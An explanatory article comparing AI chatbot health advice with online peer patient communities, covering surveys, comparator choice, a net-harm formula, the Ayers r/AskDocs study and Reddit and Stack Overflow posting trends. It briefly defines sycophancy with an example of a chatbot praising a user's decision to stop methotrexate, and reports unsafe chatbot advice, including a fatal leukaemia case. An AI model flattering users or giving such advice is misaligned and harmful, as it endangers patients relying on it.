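# Measuring AI health advice against peer patient communities rather than doctors

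## Patients, online peer groups and chatbots as sources of health advice

A peer patient community is an online group where people with a health condition, or their carers, exchange information, advice and support, mostly without clinicians. These groups run on Facebook, Reddit, charities' websites and dedicated services such as HealthUnlocked. A chatbot is a conversational product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Researchers have mostly judged chatbots' health advice against what a doctor would say, but a smaller number have judged it against what other patients say.

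### One question, asked in two places

Suppose a 41-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis has started taking weekly methotrexate, a drug that dampens the immune system. She feels sick the day after each dose. On a Sunday evening, she asks on an arthritis forum whether this will pass and whether skipping a week would do any harm.

The first reply comes after forty minutes, from someone who had the same trouble for two months, started taking the tablets at bedtime and stopped noticing it. Another member writes that folic acid helps with the nausea, and that her clinic moved her to injections when the tablets didn't agree with her. A man who gave up methotrexate for turmeric says he feels wonderful and tells everyone to do the same. By Monday morning, 34 upvotes have pushed the bedtime reply to the top of the page. The turmeric reply has two upvotes and an irritated answer from someone whose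 joints got worse when she tried it. Somebody asks whether the poster has a fever or mouth ulcers, because with either she should ring the clinic that day. A volunteer moderator deletes a link to a supplement shop and pins a reminder to talk to the clinic before changing a dose. Eleven people write that they're sorry the poster feels rotten.

Now she types the same words into a chatbot. Within seconds she has one answer: nausea is common on this drug, folic acid and a bedtime dose often help, injections are an option, certain symptoms need a call the same day, and she should speak to her clinic before skipping anything. She can ask a follow-up question, and then another, at three in the morning. Mayo Clinic's *Can you trust AI for health advice?* has a similar example, in which someone who has been tired for weeks asks what causes fatigue and gets an organised list running from stress and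 anaemia to cancer. (The methotrexate answer is a good one because it was easy to invent a good one. Real answers vary, from chatbots and forums alike.)

Forum members reply when they are online, and the wait matters to people. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March. Of those who had used AI for health in the past year, 65% said a major reason was to get quick or immediate information or support. YouGov asked 2,494 US adults in July 2026 what advantages AI has for health information. The advantage they named most often was availability at any time (37%), followed by low cost (30%), while a third saw no advantage.

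It is harder to say which source is more private. Anyone can read the woman's post, though it is probably under a made-up name. Chen and Zhang, in *What is the Landscape of Health-Related Information on Q&A Platforms?*, a 2026 summary of their literature review, warn that researchers and AI developers may later collect such posts, and that details like age, location and diagnosis can make the writer identifiable. No other patient sees her chatbot conversation, but the company behind the chatbot may use what she typed, and Consumer Reports points out that the privacy laws that cover a doctor's office do not cover AI systems. Users seem to have mixed feelings about privacy. In KFF's March report, 36% of AI health users said a major reason they used it was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Among all adults, 77% were concerned about the privacy of medical information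 given to AI tools, yet 41% of the users had uploaded test results, doctor's notes or similar information.

Patients who ask a forum may get several conflicting answers, while a chatbot gives them one. That single conversational reply can feel clear and certain however strong or weak the evidence behind it, and it often lacks clear sources (Healthy Debate, 2026). A forum thread shows the disagreement, which helps readers who can weigh the conflicting advice but burdens those who can't. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 US adults, in which 54% had at least some difficulty knowing what to trust when health information conflicted.

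Chatbots also have no personal experience of illness or treatment. In the Pew survey, 51% of adults said it was extremely or very important that the people they get health information from have personal experience of the problem, and 75% said the same of medical training, which most forum members lack.

Doctors answer to a licensing board, but patient forums and chatbots do not. On a forum, other members can contradict bad advice, readers can vote the post down, and a moderator can delete it. A chatbot's developer can change the model for everyone, but only the patient is likely to see a particular answer, so nobody else can be expected to correct it before the patient acts on it.

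### Facts, recommendations and company

In *Quality and Misinformation About Health Conditions in Online Peer Support Groups*, a review of 14 articles, Treadgold (2025) distinguishes between the information, advice and peer support that members exchange. Information is factual knowledge that doesn't rest on anyone's opinion, such as the effect of folic acid on nausea. Advice is a recommendation for action based on someone's experience, such as taking it at bedtime. Peer support means sharing personal experiences and giving one another emotional, social or practical help, so it includes both expressions of sympathy and accounts from members who have been through the same thing.

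Treadgold's definition ties advice to experience, so a chatbot could never give advice under it. For comparing chatbots with peer groups, it makes more sense to count any recommendation for action as advice, whatever its source. Researchers use the term "disposition" for a recommendation about the patient's next step, such as self-care, a doctor's appointment ("Ring the clinic today") or an ambulance.

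The woman asked for a fact (whether it passes) and a recommendation (whether she could skip a week). She may well also have wanted the company of someone in the same position, which a chatbot can't provide even though it can produce sympathetic sentences.

The evidence is mixed on whether people turn to peer groups more for information or for emotional support. *Peer-Generated Health Information* (2016) reports on focus groups with 89 members of online health communities, representing 77 communities and 50 conditions. These members valued other patients' posts mainly as an alternative source of information on treatment options, self-care and questions to ask their doctor, and less as emotional support. They also recognised that the posts were anecdotes. Chen and Zhang put far more weight on reassurance. In the research they reviewed, many readers were drawn to compassionate, relatable answers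 even when those weren't the most medically accurate.

The difference may partly reflect who took part. The focus groups consisted of established members, while Chen and Zhang describe platforms that also draw teenagers, carers and people with stigmatised conditions. People probably also find it easier to tell a researcher that they wanted treatment information than that they were frightened. A later poll, published in KFF's June report (KFF, 2026), doesn't settle the matter. It found that 36% of adults who use social media for health gave learning from people with the same condition or similar experiences as a major reason, and 35% gave "immediate information or support", which combines two of the three kinds of help.

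### How many people use each source

Estimates of how many Americans ask chatbots about health range from 22% to 62%, and much of the difference comes from how the questions are worded. Pasquini and colleagues found that 22% got health information from chatbots at least sometimes in October 2025, or 40% including those who did so rarely. In KFF's March report, 32% had used AI for physical or mental health advice in the past year. Merck Manuals' *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026) reports the highest figure, 62%, from a Harris Poll of 2,057 adults that counted Siri and Google Assistant as AI tools.

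Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. It found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, most often to get information quickly (28%) or to work out what is causing symptoms (25%). Some 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Use was more common among adults under 30 (44%) than among those 65 and over (17%), and among four-year college graduates (44%) than among people with a high school education or less (23%).

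The 34% is lower than the 40% from eight months earlier, but the questions differ too much for this to show a decline. KFF's figures for regular use are a better guide to the trend. In May 2026, 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* also reports growth, with the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over.

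Peer patient communities are harder to count because pollsters seldom ask about them by name. Pasquini and colleagues found that 66% of adults get health information at least sometimes from people with a similar health issue, but this is far too broad because it includes a sister or colleague with the same illness as well as strangers online. YouGov asked adults where they had first turned for health information in the past three months, and 2% named online forums or communities, compared with 8% for AI tools, 5% for social media and 24% for search engines. That figure is too narrow because it leaves out people who started elsewhere and then reached a community. Most of the focus group members in *Peer-Generated Health Information* had come across other patients' posts by accident during a web search, and people like them would probably have told YouGov "search engine".

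According to KFF's June report, about 60% of adults use social media for health information at all, and 36% of those say a major reason is to learn from people with the same condition or similar experiences. That gives a rough intermediate estimate of a little over a fifth of all adults, which still includes people who watch one patient's videos and never join a group.

### How far people trust them

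In polls of the general public, more people trust online medical forums than chatbots. In Research!America's *How trustworthy are the following sources of medical and health information?*, 61.0% rated online medical forums very or somewhat trustworthy in 2026, up from 55.3% in 2025. That 61.0% includes 43.8% who chose "somewhat". In KFF's March report, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, against 18% of those who hadn't. Weighting the two groups by size gives about a third of all adults, roughly half the figure for forums. The comparison is loose because "somewhat trustworthy" is an easy answer to choose, and some people may have pictured a forum where doctors answer the questions.

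The gap nearly disappears among people who use the sources. Pasquini and colleagues asked everyone who ever gets health information from a source to rate that information. The table gives the percentage who chose "extremely" or "very" for each quality.

| Source, rated by its own users | Accurate | Convenient | Personalised | Easy to understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care providers | 65 | 49 | 52 | 55 |
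| Major health websites | 48 | 59 | 10 | 42 |
| People with a similar health issue | 22 | 28 | 29 | 44 |
| AI chatbots | 18 | 48 | 23 | 41 |
| Social media | 7 | 40 | 11 | 30 |

Chatbots and fellow patients are far apart only in the convenience column. The four-point difference on accuracy is weak evidence, since different people rated each source and the fellow patients include friends and relatives. Among people who get health information from chatbots often or extremely often, 45% called it highly accurate, against 13% of less frequent users. Trust may lead people to use chatbots more, or use may build trust, and we can't tell which from a single survey. The accuracy ratings are also opinions, and people can be wrong about how accurate their sources are.

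### Terms for judging an answer

A comparator, or baseline, is the source of advice against which researchers judge the chatbot. If the chatbot had left out the warning about fever and mouth ulcers, the omission would be serious compared with a rheumatologist's answer, but the chatbot would do no worse on that point than a forum thread where nobody mentioned it either. The counterfactual source is a narrower idea. It is what this woman would have consulted for the same question if there had been no chatbot, which might have been the forum, a search engine, the clinic's phone line or nothing.

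Misinformation is a health claim that is false or unsupported by the evidence at the time, whatever the speaker's intent. A well-meaning person who tells everyone to swap methotrexate for turmeric is still spreading misinformation, whereas "I felt better on turmeric" is a report of one person's experience. Anyone grading a forum has to make this distinction for each post. Reviewers also use broader labels such as "problematic" and "unsafe", which each study defines differently, so percentages from different studies may not measure the same thing.

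Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a chatbot is sycophantic if it congratulates the woman on listening to her body when she writes that the drug is obviously poisoning her and she has decided to stop. A kind reply that tells her she may be mistaken is polite without being sycophantic.

Grading answers for any of this takes judgement, so it matters whether two graders would reach the same verdict. Inter-rater agreement is the measure of that. Researchers often express it as kappa, which shows how far two raters agree beyond chance:

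kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two doctors read the same 100 answers and each marks 10 as unsafe, but only 5 of those are the same answers. They agree on 90 of the 100 (5 unsafe, 85 safe). Two people who each marked 10 answers at random would agree on 82 on average, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa is more useful than the percentage of agreement when unsafe answers are rare, because that percentage can be high even when, as here, each doctor rated as safe half of the answers the other marked unsafe.

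## How the choice of comparator changes the verdict

Suppose reviewers decide that 5% of a chatbot's answers could harm the person who asked. Using that chatbot is probably worse than phoning a rheumatology nurse but better than taking a patient forum's advice about turmeric, so the verdict depends on which of these the person would otherwise have done.

Clinical trials have the same problem. *Estimating the true effectiveness of smoking cessation interventions under variable comparator conditions*, an analysis of stop-smoking trials, builds on earlier findings that comparison groups vary a lot between trials and that this affects how effective a treatment appears. A stop-smoking course will tend to look better when compared with a leaflet than with another course. Researchers also tend to describe their comparison groups poorly, which makes it hard for readers to allow for the difference.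 *Early technology review* describes an expert panel that advised changing a planned comparator to one closer to current practice. Without the change, the trial would have reported comparisons that were irrelevant to health professionals and payers.

### Four comparators

Comparing a chatbot with a doctor shows how close its advice comes to a professional's. This matters to a hospital that wants a chatbot to draft replies to patients' messages, since a clinician would otherwise write them, and to anyone who could see a doctor and is deciding whether to. The comparison is much less useful to a woman who has a question about her methotrexate on a Sunday evening, when her clinic is shut.

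A comparison with peers shows whether someone with arthritis would get a better answer from a chatbot than from an arthritis forum. That matters to people who belong to such a forum or would otherwise have found one, and to a charity deciding whether to fund a forum or a chatbot. It has little relevance to people who would never use a forum.

Researchers can also let the comparison group use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine, a forum, a relative or a leaflet from the clinic. This is called a usual-source control, and researchers at Oxford have run a trial with one. It comes closest to the counterfactual source, because people in the control group do roughly what they would have done anyway. But because they use a mix of sources, a trial in which the chatbot does better won't necessarily show whether it beat the forums, the search engines or both.

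The remaining comparator is no advice at all. How hard it is to do better than that depends on the complaint. Most colds clear up without advice, so advice about them can mainly cause problems. With chest pain, doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice.

Sometimes researchers compare one chatbot with another. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) opens with the public's move from "Dr. Google" to chatbots, but in one of its comparisons seven medical professionals judged ordinary models against models that could consult a medical curriculum. That comparison helps a developer choose a design, but it doesn't show whether either version beats a Google search, the comparison many patients have in mind. In *Generative AI Chatbot for Diabetes Management*, a 2025 study, one patient said that a search portal returns a long list that takes time to go through, while the chatbot answers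 at once.

### The doctor comparison that took place on Reddit

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) became the model for comparing chatbots with doctors. The team randomly selected 195 exchanges from October 2022 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members where people post medical questions and volunteers answer them. Moderators check the credentials of health professionals, which the forum shows beside each reply. The team kept the question and the first reply by a verified physician from each exchange. On 22 and 23 December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, they pasted each question into a fresh ChatGPT session running GPT-3.5 and saved the answer.

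Three health professionals then read each question with both replies, in random order and with giveaway phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" removed. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. They also scored each reply's quality and empathy from 1 to 5, and the team averaged the three raters' scores.

| Average rating | Chatbot replies | Physician replies |
|---|---|---|
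| Good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Less than acceptable quality | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |

Length accounts for some of the gap. The physicians' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of physicians' replies, the chatbot's share of preferences fell to 62.0%. Tone seems to have mattered too. All three raters preferred the chatbot's reply to a runner who had hit their head on a metal bar. On average, they rated the physician's list of warning signs slightly higher for quality (4.67 against 4.33), but the chatbot's reply much higher for empathy (4.67 against 2.33).

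The raters were also co-authors of the paper, nobody had validated the rating scales, and no patients took part in the rating. The raters considered accuracy and fabricated information only as part of overall quality and didn't check either set of replies for them separately, which is the biggest gap for a question about harm. Kreitmair (2025), in *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, objects to the empathy result, arguing that a chatbot has no feelings to share and so can't be empathetic, however warm its wording. The ratings are still evidence of how the wording came across to health professionals.

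The study took its questions from Reddit's r/AskDocs but compared ChatGPT only with physicians. Anyone may reply on the forum, but the team left out replies from laypeople, and from health professionals who weren't physicians, because they expected physicians' answers to be better. People use the forum to ask doctors questions, so it is quite unlike a group of people who share an illness. The raters also saw only one physician's reply to each question, not the exchanges in longer threads, where members ask for details, disagree and vote.

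The study assumed that physicians beat laypeople but did not test this, so even if ChatGPT beats physicians, it may not beat laypeople. The assumption is sensible when someone asks whether a lump needs urgent attention. It is weaker when someone asks how long the nausea from methotrexate lasted for other people and what got them through it, because a doctor who has never taken the drug may have less to go on than forty people who have.

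The comparison with doctors is itself unusual, because the physicians were volunteers answering strangers without medical records or an examination. A patient's own doctor might do much better, or might do worse at the end of a long clinic.

Later studies have varied the design but kept doctors as the comparator. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, from 2024, also took its human answers from a web forum, again written by experienced physicians. Physicians who rated both sets scored ChatGPT's answers higher for correctness and found potentially harmful advice in them less often. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a 2025 study of messages from people with cancer, had a panel of patients do some of the rating. On patient education, the panel rated the chatbot's answers "not trustworthy" or "slightly trustworthy" about 22% of the time, and the physicians'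 answers about as often. On medical decisions, the chatbot got those low ratings 49% of the time and the physicians 7%.

### Averaging over the alternatives

People who ask chatbots about their health have different alternatives, so a realistic baseline has to be an average. Let w_k be the share of askers who would otherwise have used source k, and let h_k be the rate of harmful advice from that source. The shares add up to 1. If h_AI is the chatbot's own rate of harmful advice, then:

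net effect = h_AI − Σ (w_k × h_k)

The sum is the rate of harmful advice these people would have encountered without the chatbot. The chatbot reduces harmful advice if the result is negative and increases it if the result is positive.

In an invented example, 5% of the chatbot's advice is harmful, compared with 1% of doctors' advice, 12% of forum advice and 8% of what people find by searching the web. In group A, 10% of askers would otherwise have seen a doctor, 30% would have used a forum and 60% would have searched the web. The average harm rate of their alternatives is 0.10 × 1% + 0.30 × 12% + 0.60 × 8% = 8.5%, so the net effect is −3.5 percentage points and the chatbot reduces harm. In group B, 60% would have seen a doctor, 20% would have used a forum and 20% would have searched the web. Their alternatives average 4.6%, so the net effect is +0.4 points and the same chatbot slightly increases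 harm.

The next table applies these invented rates to 1,000 people who ask for advice. "Before" is the number who would get harmful advice from their usual source, and "after" is the number who would get it from the chatbot.

| Would otherwise use | Group A: askers | Before | After | Group B: askers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 100 | 1 | 5 | 600 | 6 | 30 |
| Forum | 300 | 36 | 15 | 200 | 24 | 10 |
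| Search | 600 | 48 | 30 | 200 | 16 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 85 | 50 | 1,000 | 46 | 50 |

Even in group A, where 35 fewer people get harmful advice, those who used the chatbot instead of seeing a doctor are worse off. At these rates, the chatbot stops helping overall once 52% of its users would otherwise have seen a doctor, if the rest divide between forums and search as in group A. If they divide as in group B, the threshold is 56%.

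People who would have done nothing can go into the formula too, but their harm rate is hard to guess. Take a third invented group in which half would have done nothing, 10% would have seen a doctor, and forums and search would have had 20% each. If 2% of those who do nothing come to harm, the alternatives average 5.1% and the chatbot makes almost no difference. If 10% do, the average is 9.1% and the chatbot looks very good. (For this group the formula has to count harm from missing advice as well as harm from bad advice.)

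Each harm rate also has to match the group of people it is applied to. Someone who would have rung the clinic may well have a more serious problem than someone who would have browsed a forum, and a chatbot may do worse on serious problems. Using the chatbot's average rate in every row hides any such difference. The papers that supply the rates may also define "harmful" differently.

The formula also assumes that the chatbot replaces the other source, but people often use both. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of 5,660 US adults from late 2025. Of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 59% said one reason was to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56% said one reason was to do research after seeing one. For these people, the useful comparison is between a doctor alone and a doctor plus a chatbot. Adding a chatbot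 can help, and 46% of recent users said AI made them more confident in talking to a provider. But it can also take time away from the appointment. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, complains in Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they’ve asked AI* of spending the first ten minutes of a 15-minute appointment talking a patient out of what a chatbot had told them to do. People may also combine chatbots with forums, in which case the calculation still has to account for the forum's harm rate.

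### What a harm rate leaves out

In a harm rate, advice that leads to a week of avoidable nausea counts the same as advice that leads someone to ignore a serious infection. Suppose (again with invented figures) that one in ten of the chatbot's harmful answers could cause serious injury, but only one in a hundred of the forum's could. The chatbot would then give seriously dangerous advice 0.5% of the time and the forum 0.12% of the time, even though the forum gives harmful advice more often overall. Researchers can account for severity by weighting each harmful answer by its likely consequences, if reviewers can agree on the weights.

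The harm also depends on how often people follow bad advice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that forum readers act on one in ten of the harmful suggestions they read and chatbot users act on four in ten. A 12% rate of harmful advice on the forum then leads to harmful action 1.2% of the time, and a 5% rate from the chatbot leads to it 2% of the time. Real figures are hard to get. In West Health's survey, 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. Because they had noticed the problem, many of them presumably ignored the advice. The survey couldn't count people who were given unsafe advice and didn't notice. According to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, about 42% of people in KFF's March poll who asked AI about their physical health did not go on to consult a doctor or other professional, who might have caught unsafe advice.

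A full comparison would subtract each source's harms from its benefits. A source that replied "see your doctor" to everything would have a very low harm rate, but it would be almost useless to the woman with nausea, who wants to know about folic acid and bedtime doses. Some benefits have nothing to do with accuracy, such as eleven people saying they're sorry she feels rotten. Reviewers find it much easier to mark an answer as wrong than to measure the value of that sympathy.

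### The case for judging by the status quo

In January 2026, MIT Technology Review used self-driving cars to argue that health chatbots should be judged against the advice people would otherwise get. Self-driving cars and human drivers both sometimes crash, and a city deciding whether to allow the cars has good reason to ask which causes more injuries on the same streets, because a ban would send passengers back to human drivers. If the cars already crash less than people do, waiting until they never crash will mean more injuries in the meantime. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that gives some bad advice may still be worth having if people would otherwise get worse advice.

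The analogy with self-driving cars is only partly valid. Police and insurers record crashes, and companies that run self-driving cars know how many miles they have covered, so researchers can calculate crash rates for both human drivers and self-driving cars. Nobody keeps a comparable record of what happens after people take advice from a forum or a chatbot. A ride in a driverless taxi also replaces another ride, whereas someone with a health question can ask a chatbot, a forum and a doctor on the same day.

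Several people who work in or write about health care have made the same argument without referring to cars. Laura Adams, an adviser on AI to the National Academy of Medicine, told Scientific American that AI should be compared with reality, in which the alternative may be no care at all, rather than with perfection. In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Wachter calls AI advice "substantially better than nothing" and rates it above a second cousin's, though not as a replacement for a doctor. The Week's *AI*, a February 2026 round-up of opinion, quotes Wachter calling it "unreasonable and counterproductive" to wait for perfection. It also quotes the columnist Matthew Allen, who points out that real health care often means long waits, brief visits and a large bill. These are informed opinions about the harm rates of the alternatives, not measurements.

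There is better evidence that some people lack a doctor to ask. In KFF's March poll, reported in June, 19% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider. West Health found that 16% of recent users had turned to AI partly because they couldn't access a provider, and 21% partly because they didn't have time to make an appointment.

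OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports, from the company's own message data, that users in underserved rural communities send ChatGPT nearly 600,000 health care messages a week and that seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. But a clinic open from nine to five on weekdays is closed for 128 of the week's 168 hours, or 76% of the time, so people asking questions at random times would produce a figure similar to the second one. Many of the questions asked outside clinic hours could also have waited until morning.

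### Objections to a peer baseline

Many people feel that a company whose product gives health advice owes its users more than a stranger on a forum does. The company makes money from the product and can test its answers before release, and most users can't check what they are told. KFF Health News' *‘Dr. Google’ Meets Its Match* reported in 2023 that many doctors wanted AI medical tools to go through an approval process like the US Food and Drug Administration's for drugs, although it was unclear how this would apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

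Developers can answer that they don't sell a medical product. Anthropic told Scientific American that Claude is "not designed or marketed for making clinical diagnoses" and should be used to help people prepare for conversations with their doctors. That answer is only partly convincing when so many people ask chatbots medical questions and another developer describes AI as a "healthcare ally". A better answer is that what a company owes its users is a separate question from whether they are better off. A chatbot could give safer advice than any forum, and its developer could still be at fault for leaving in a dangerous error that it knew how to fix. Even drug approval depends on comparison, since trials usually test a new drug against a placebo or an existing treatment.

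A single chatbot mistake can also reach a great many people. More than 40 million ask ChatGPT a health question every day, according to OpenAI figures in Axios' *The era of Doctor AI is already here* (2026). *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) warns that millions of patients could be receiving unsafe advice, but it rated chatbots' answers on an absolute scale, so it can't show how those patients would have fared elsewhere. A larger number of questions doesn't by itself change which source is safer, because it multiplies the harmful answers from both. At the invented rates for group A, a million questions would produce 50,000 harmful answers from the chatbot and 85,000 from the alternatives.

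Forum members, however, tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas a chatbot that is wrong about skipping a dose of methotrexate may be wrong for nearly everyone who asks that week. Its developer can fix that error for all users, while nobody can remove a false remedy from a thousand old threads. But a careless update can also introduce a new error for all users. This is a strong case for monitoring chatbots closely and checking them again after every update, but not much of a reason to send people back to forums that mislead them more often.

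Another objection is that a low bar takes away the pressure to improve. Kimani (2026), in *Cared for But Not Cared About?*, gives the example of an anxious student who turns at midnight to a chatbot provided by the university. The student feels heard and gets to sleep, but nobody has assessed how serious the distress is or taken responsibility for what happens next. Kimani borrows the term "care-patch" for this kind of support, which is valuable because human help is scarce but doesn't make it less scarce. The university could then mistake the chatbot's partial success for proof that it has provided enough support, when it should take the demand as a sign that it hasn't. Kreitmair similarly argues that staff shortages don't oblige hospitals and clinics to offer patients inadequate encounters, because there may be other ways to deal with the shortages.

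Both writers are concerned mainly with institutions that would otherwise have to provide a person. They have less to say against someone at home asking ChatGPT a question that no clinician was going to answer, and Kreitmair accepts chatbots for factual medical questions as long as they supplement clinicians and don't imitate human warmth. The two standards can also be used together, since a comparison with peers shows whether people are better off today and a comparison with doctors shows how much room there is to improve. Ignoring the peer comparison to keep pressure on developers may leave patients worse off while they wait.

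If chatbots draw knowledgeable members away from patient forums, the answers on those forums may get worse. A chatbot that hadn't improved would then look better every year by comparison. Researchers could guard against this by keeping a sample of forum answers from before chatbots became popular and comparing new models with both those answers and current threads.

Finally, some users would have seen a doctor if they hadn't used AI. In West Health's survey, 84% of recent users still saw a provider, but 14% said that what AI told them led them to skip a provider they would otherwise have seen. (West Health puts this at roughly 14 million adults, but 14% of the 66 million users it counts would be about 9 million.) For these users, peers are the wrong comparator, and the consequences of bad advice can be grave. Scientific American describes a 75-year-old Seattle man who died of a treatable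 leukaemia in December 2025, having reportedly refused treatment because AI-generated evidence wrongly suggested he had a rare complication. Because he had already been offered treatment, a forum would have been a poor baseline for judging that advice.

This objection is a reason not to assume that everyone's alternative is a forum, and the formula can account for it by giving doctors a larger share. A share of 14% is far below the invented example's break-even point of a little over half. That is mildly reassuring, but the survey asked about a month of use rather than each question, and some skipped visits may have been unnecessary while others were urgent. The shares also differ by income. Among recent users, 32% of those earning less than $24,000 a year had used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. The same chatbot could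 therefore be a clear improvement for poorer users but worse than the alternative for richer users who skip an appointment to use it.

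## Whether chatbots replace peer communities or are used alongside them

In the net-effect formula, the weight on peer communities is the share of chatbot users who would otherwise have asked other patients. Pollsters don't seem to have asked about that share directly, so the best evidence is indirect. If chatbots draw people away from peer groups, posts in those groups should have fallen after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Most researchers who have looked for such a fall studied programming forums.

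### The fall in posts on Stack Overflow

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates how ChatGPT affected posting on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Weekly posts there had already been falling for years, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have counted that decline as an effect of ChatGPT. The paper therefore uses a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change on Stack Overflow and subtracts the change over the same weeks on four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had trouble getting access to ChatGPT, and two were mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics.

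Relative to those sites, posts fell by an average of 15% over the six months after the release, and the gap reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. Votes on posts barely changed, which suggests that people weren't only taking their worst questions to ChatGPT. In *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated a similar average fall in questions (14%) but found that simpler and weaker questions were more likely to disappear. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that new questions continued to decline, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024, although they think AI sped up the decline rather than causing all of it.

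Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, estimated that ChatGPT reduced daily visits to Stack Overflow by about 12%, or roughly a million a day. They found no sign of a fall in posts in Reddit communities where developers discuss the same topics. They attribute the difference to "social fabric", meaning that Stack Overflow is for exchanging information, while members of the Reddit communities also have social ties that a chatbot can't easily replace.

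If that's right, patient groups should be even less likely to be replaced. But Burtch and colleagues didn't measure social ties, and they warn that their results may apply only to software communities. The two sites also differ in other ways, including how strictly they moderate questions.

Health is probably different. A programmer can run a chatbot's code and often see within a minute whether it works. The woman with arthritis can't test advice about skipping methotrexate that quickly, so she has more reason to ask people who have tried it. Programmers also want a working answer more than company. Posts on Stack Overflow fell most for the most widely used programming languages, probably because ChatGPT was trained on more text about them. Forums for common illnesses might likewise lose more questions than forums for rare ones, but that is a guess.

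### Posts in health and advice communities

In *The Impact of ChatGPT on People's Engagement with Online Advice Communities*, Gao and Hahn (2025) studied Reddit communities that give advice on relationships, careers, health and similar topics. Their estimate for 17 communities works out to an 8.3% fall in posts. An undated National University of Singapore project page describes what appears to be an earlier version of the study, with 20 communities. It is the only source here that reports results for health separately. Posts fell less in the health and wellness communities than in the others, but comments fell more. People there may have kept asking questions but received fewer replies.

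The 8.3% estimate compares each community with itself a year earlier, so any long-running decline would look like an effect of ChatGPT. Burtch and colleagues' Reddit result relies on the same kind of comparison, so a long-running rise there could have hidden a fall caused by ChatGPT.

The best test so far is Ibrahim and Zaki's *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026). They compared 26 communities where people ask for facts or procedures, including r/AskDocs, with 90 hobby communities such as r/knitting, where a chatbot is a poor substitute for showing other people what you made. To remove seasonal swings, they compared December 2022 to May 2023 with the same six months a year earlier. Posts in the information communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. That rise could be due to chance, but the result rules out a relative fall of more than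 3.4%.

They also repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, so the true effect had to be zero. For the information communities, the estimated effects averaged almost zero, which is reassuring. For six idle-curiosity communities, such as r/explainlikeimfive, they averaged a fall of 18% a year. Posts there also fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, so a researcher who hadn't checked the earlier dates could easily have blamed the chatbot.

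| Study | Communities | Compared with | Change in posts after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Stack Overflow | Four similar sites | −15% on average, about −25% by late April 2023 |
| Burtch and colleagues | Reddit developer communities | The same communities a year earlier | No detectable fall |
| Gao and Hahn | 17 Reddit advice communities | The same communities a year earlier | −8.3% |
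| Ibrahim and Zaki | 26 Reddit information communities | 90 hobby communities | +5.1% (could be chance) |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | 29 Reddit support communities | 90 hobby communities | −1.8% (could be chance) |

The last row matters most for patient groups and is the hardest to interpret. The 29 support communities include groups for depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and giving up drinking. At the earlier dates, they had been growing by about 11% a year relative to the hobby groups. ChatGPT may have reduced their posts by more than a tenth if that growth would otherwise have continued, but it had almost no effect if the growth had already stopped. Ibrahim and Zaki sensibly draw no conclusion from the comparison between support and information communities.

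Almost none of the communities are about physical illness. Of the 26 information communities, only r/AskDocs is about human illness, and people go there to ask doctors. None of the support communities is for a condition like arthritis or diabetes.

The six-month window also ended in May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots than now. In a later comparison of 2024–25 with 2021–22, posts in the information communities rose 24% relative to the hobby groups. Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit and began showing AI summaries above its search results during the later period, so the rise is weak evidence about ChatGPT's effect, but it makes a large undetected fall in posting less likely.

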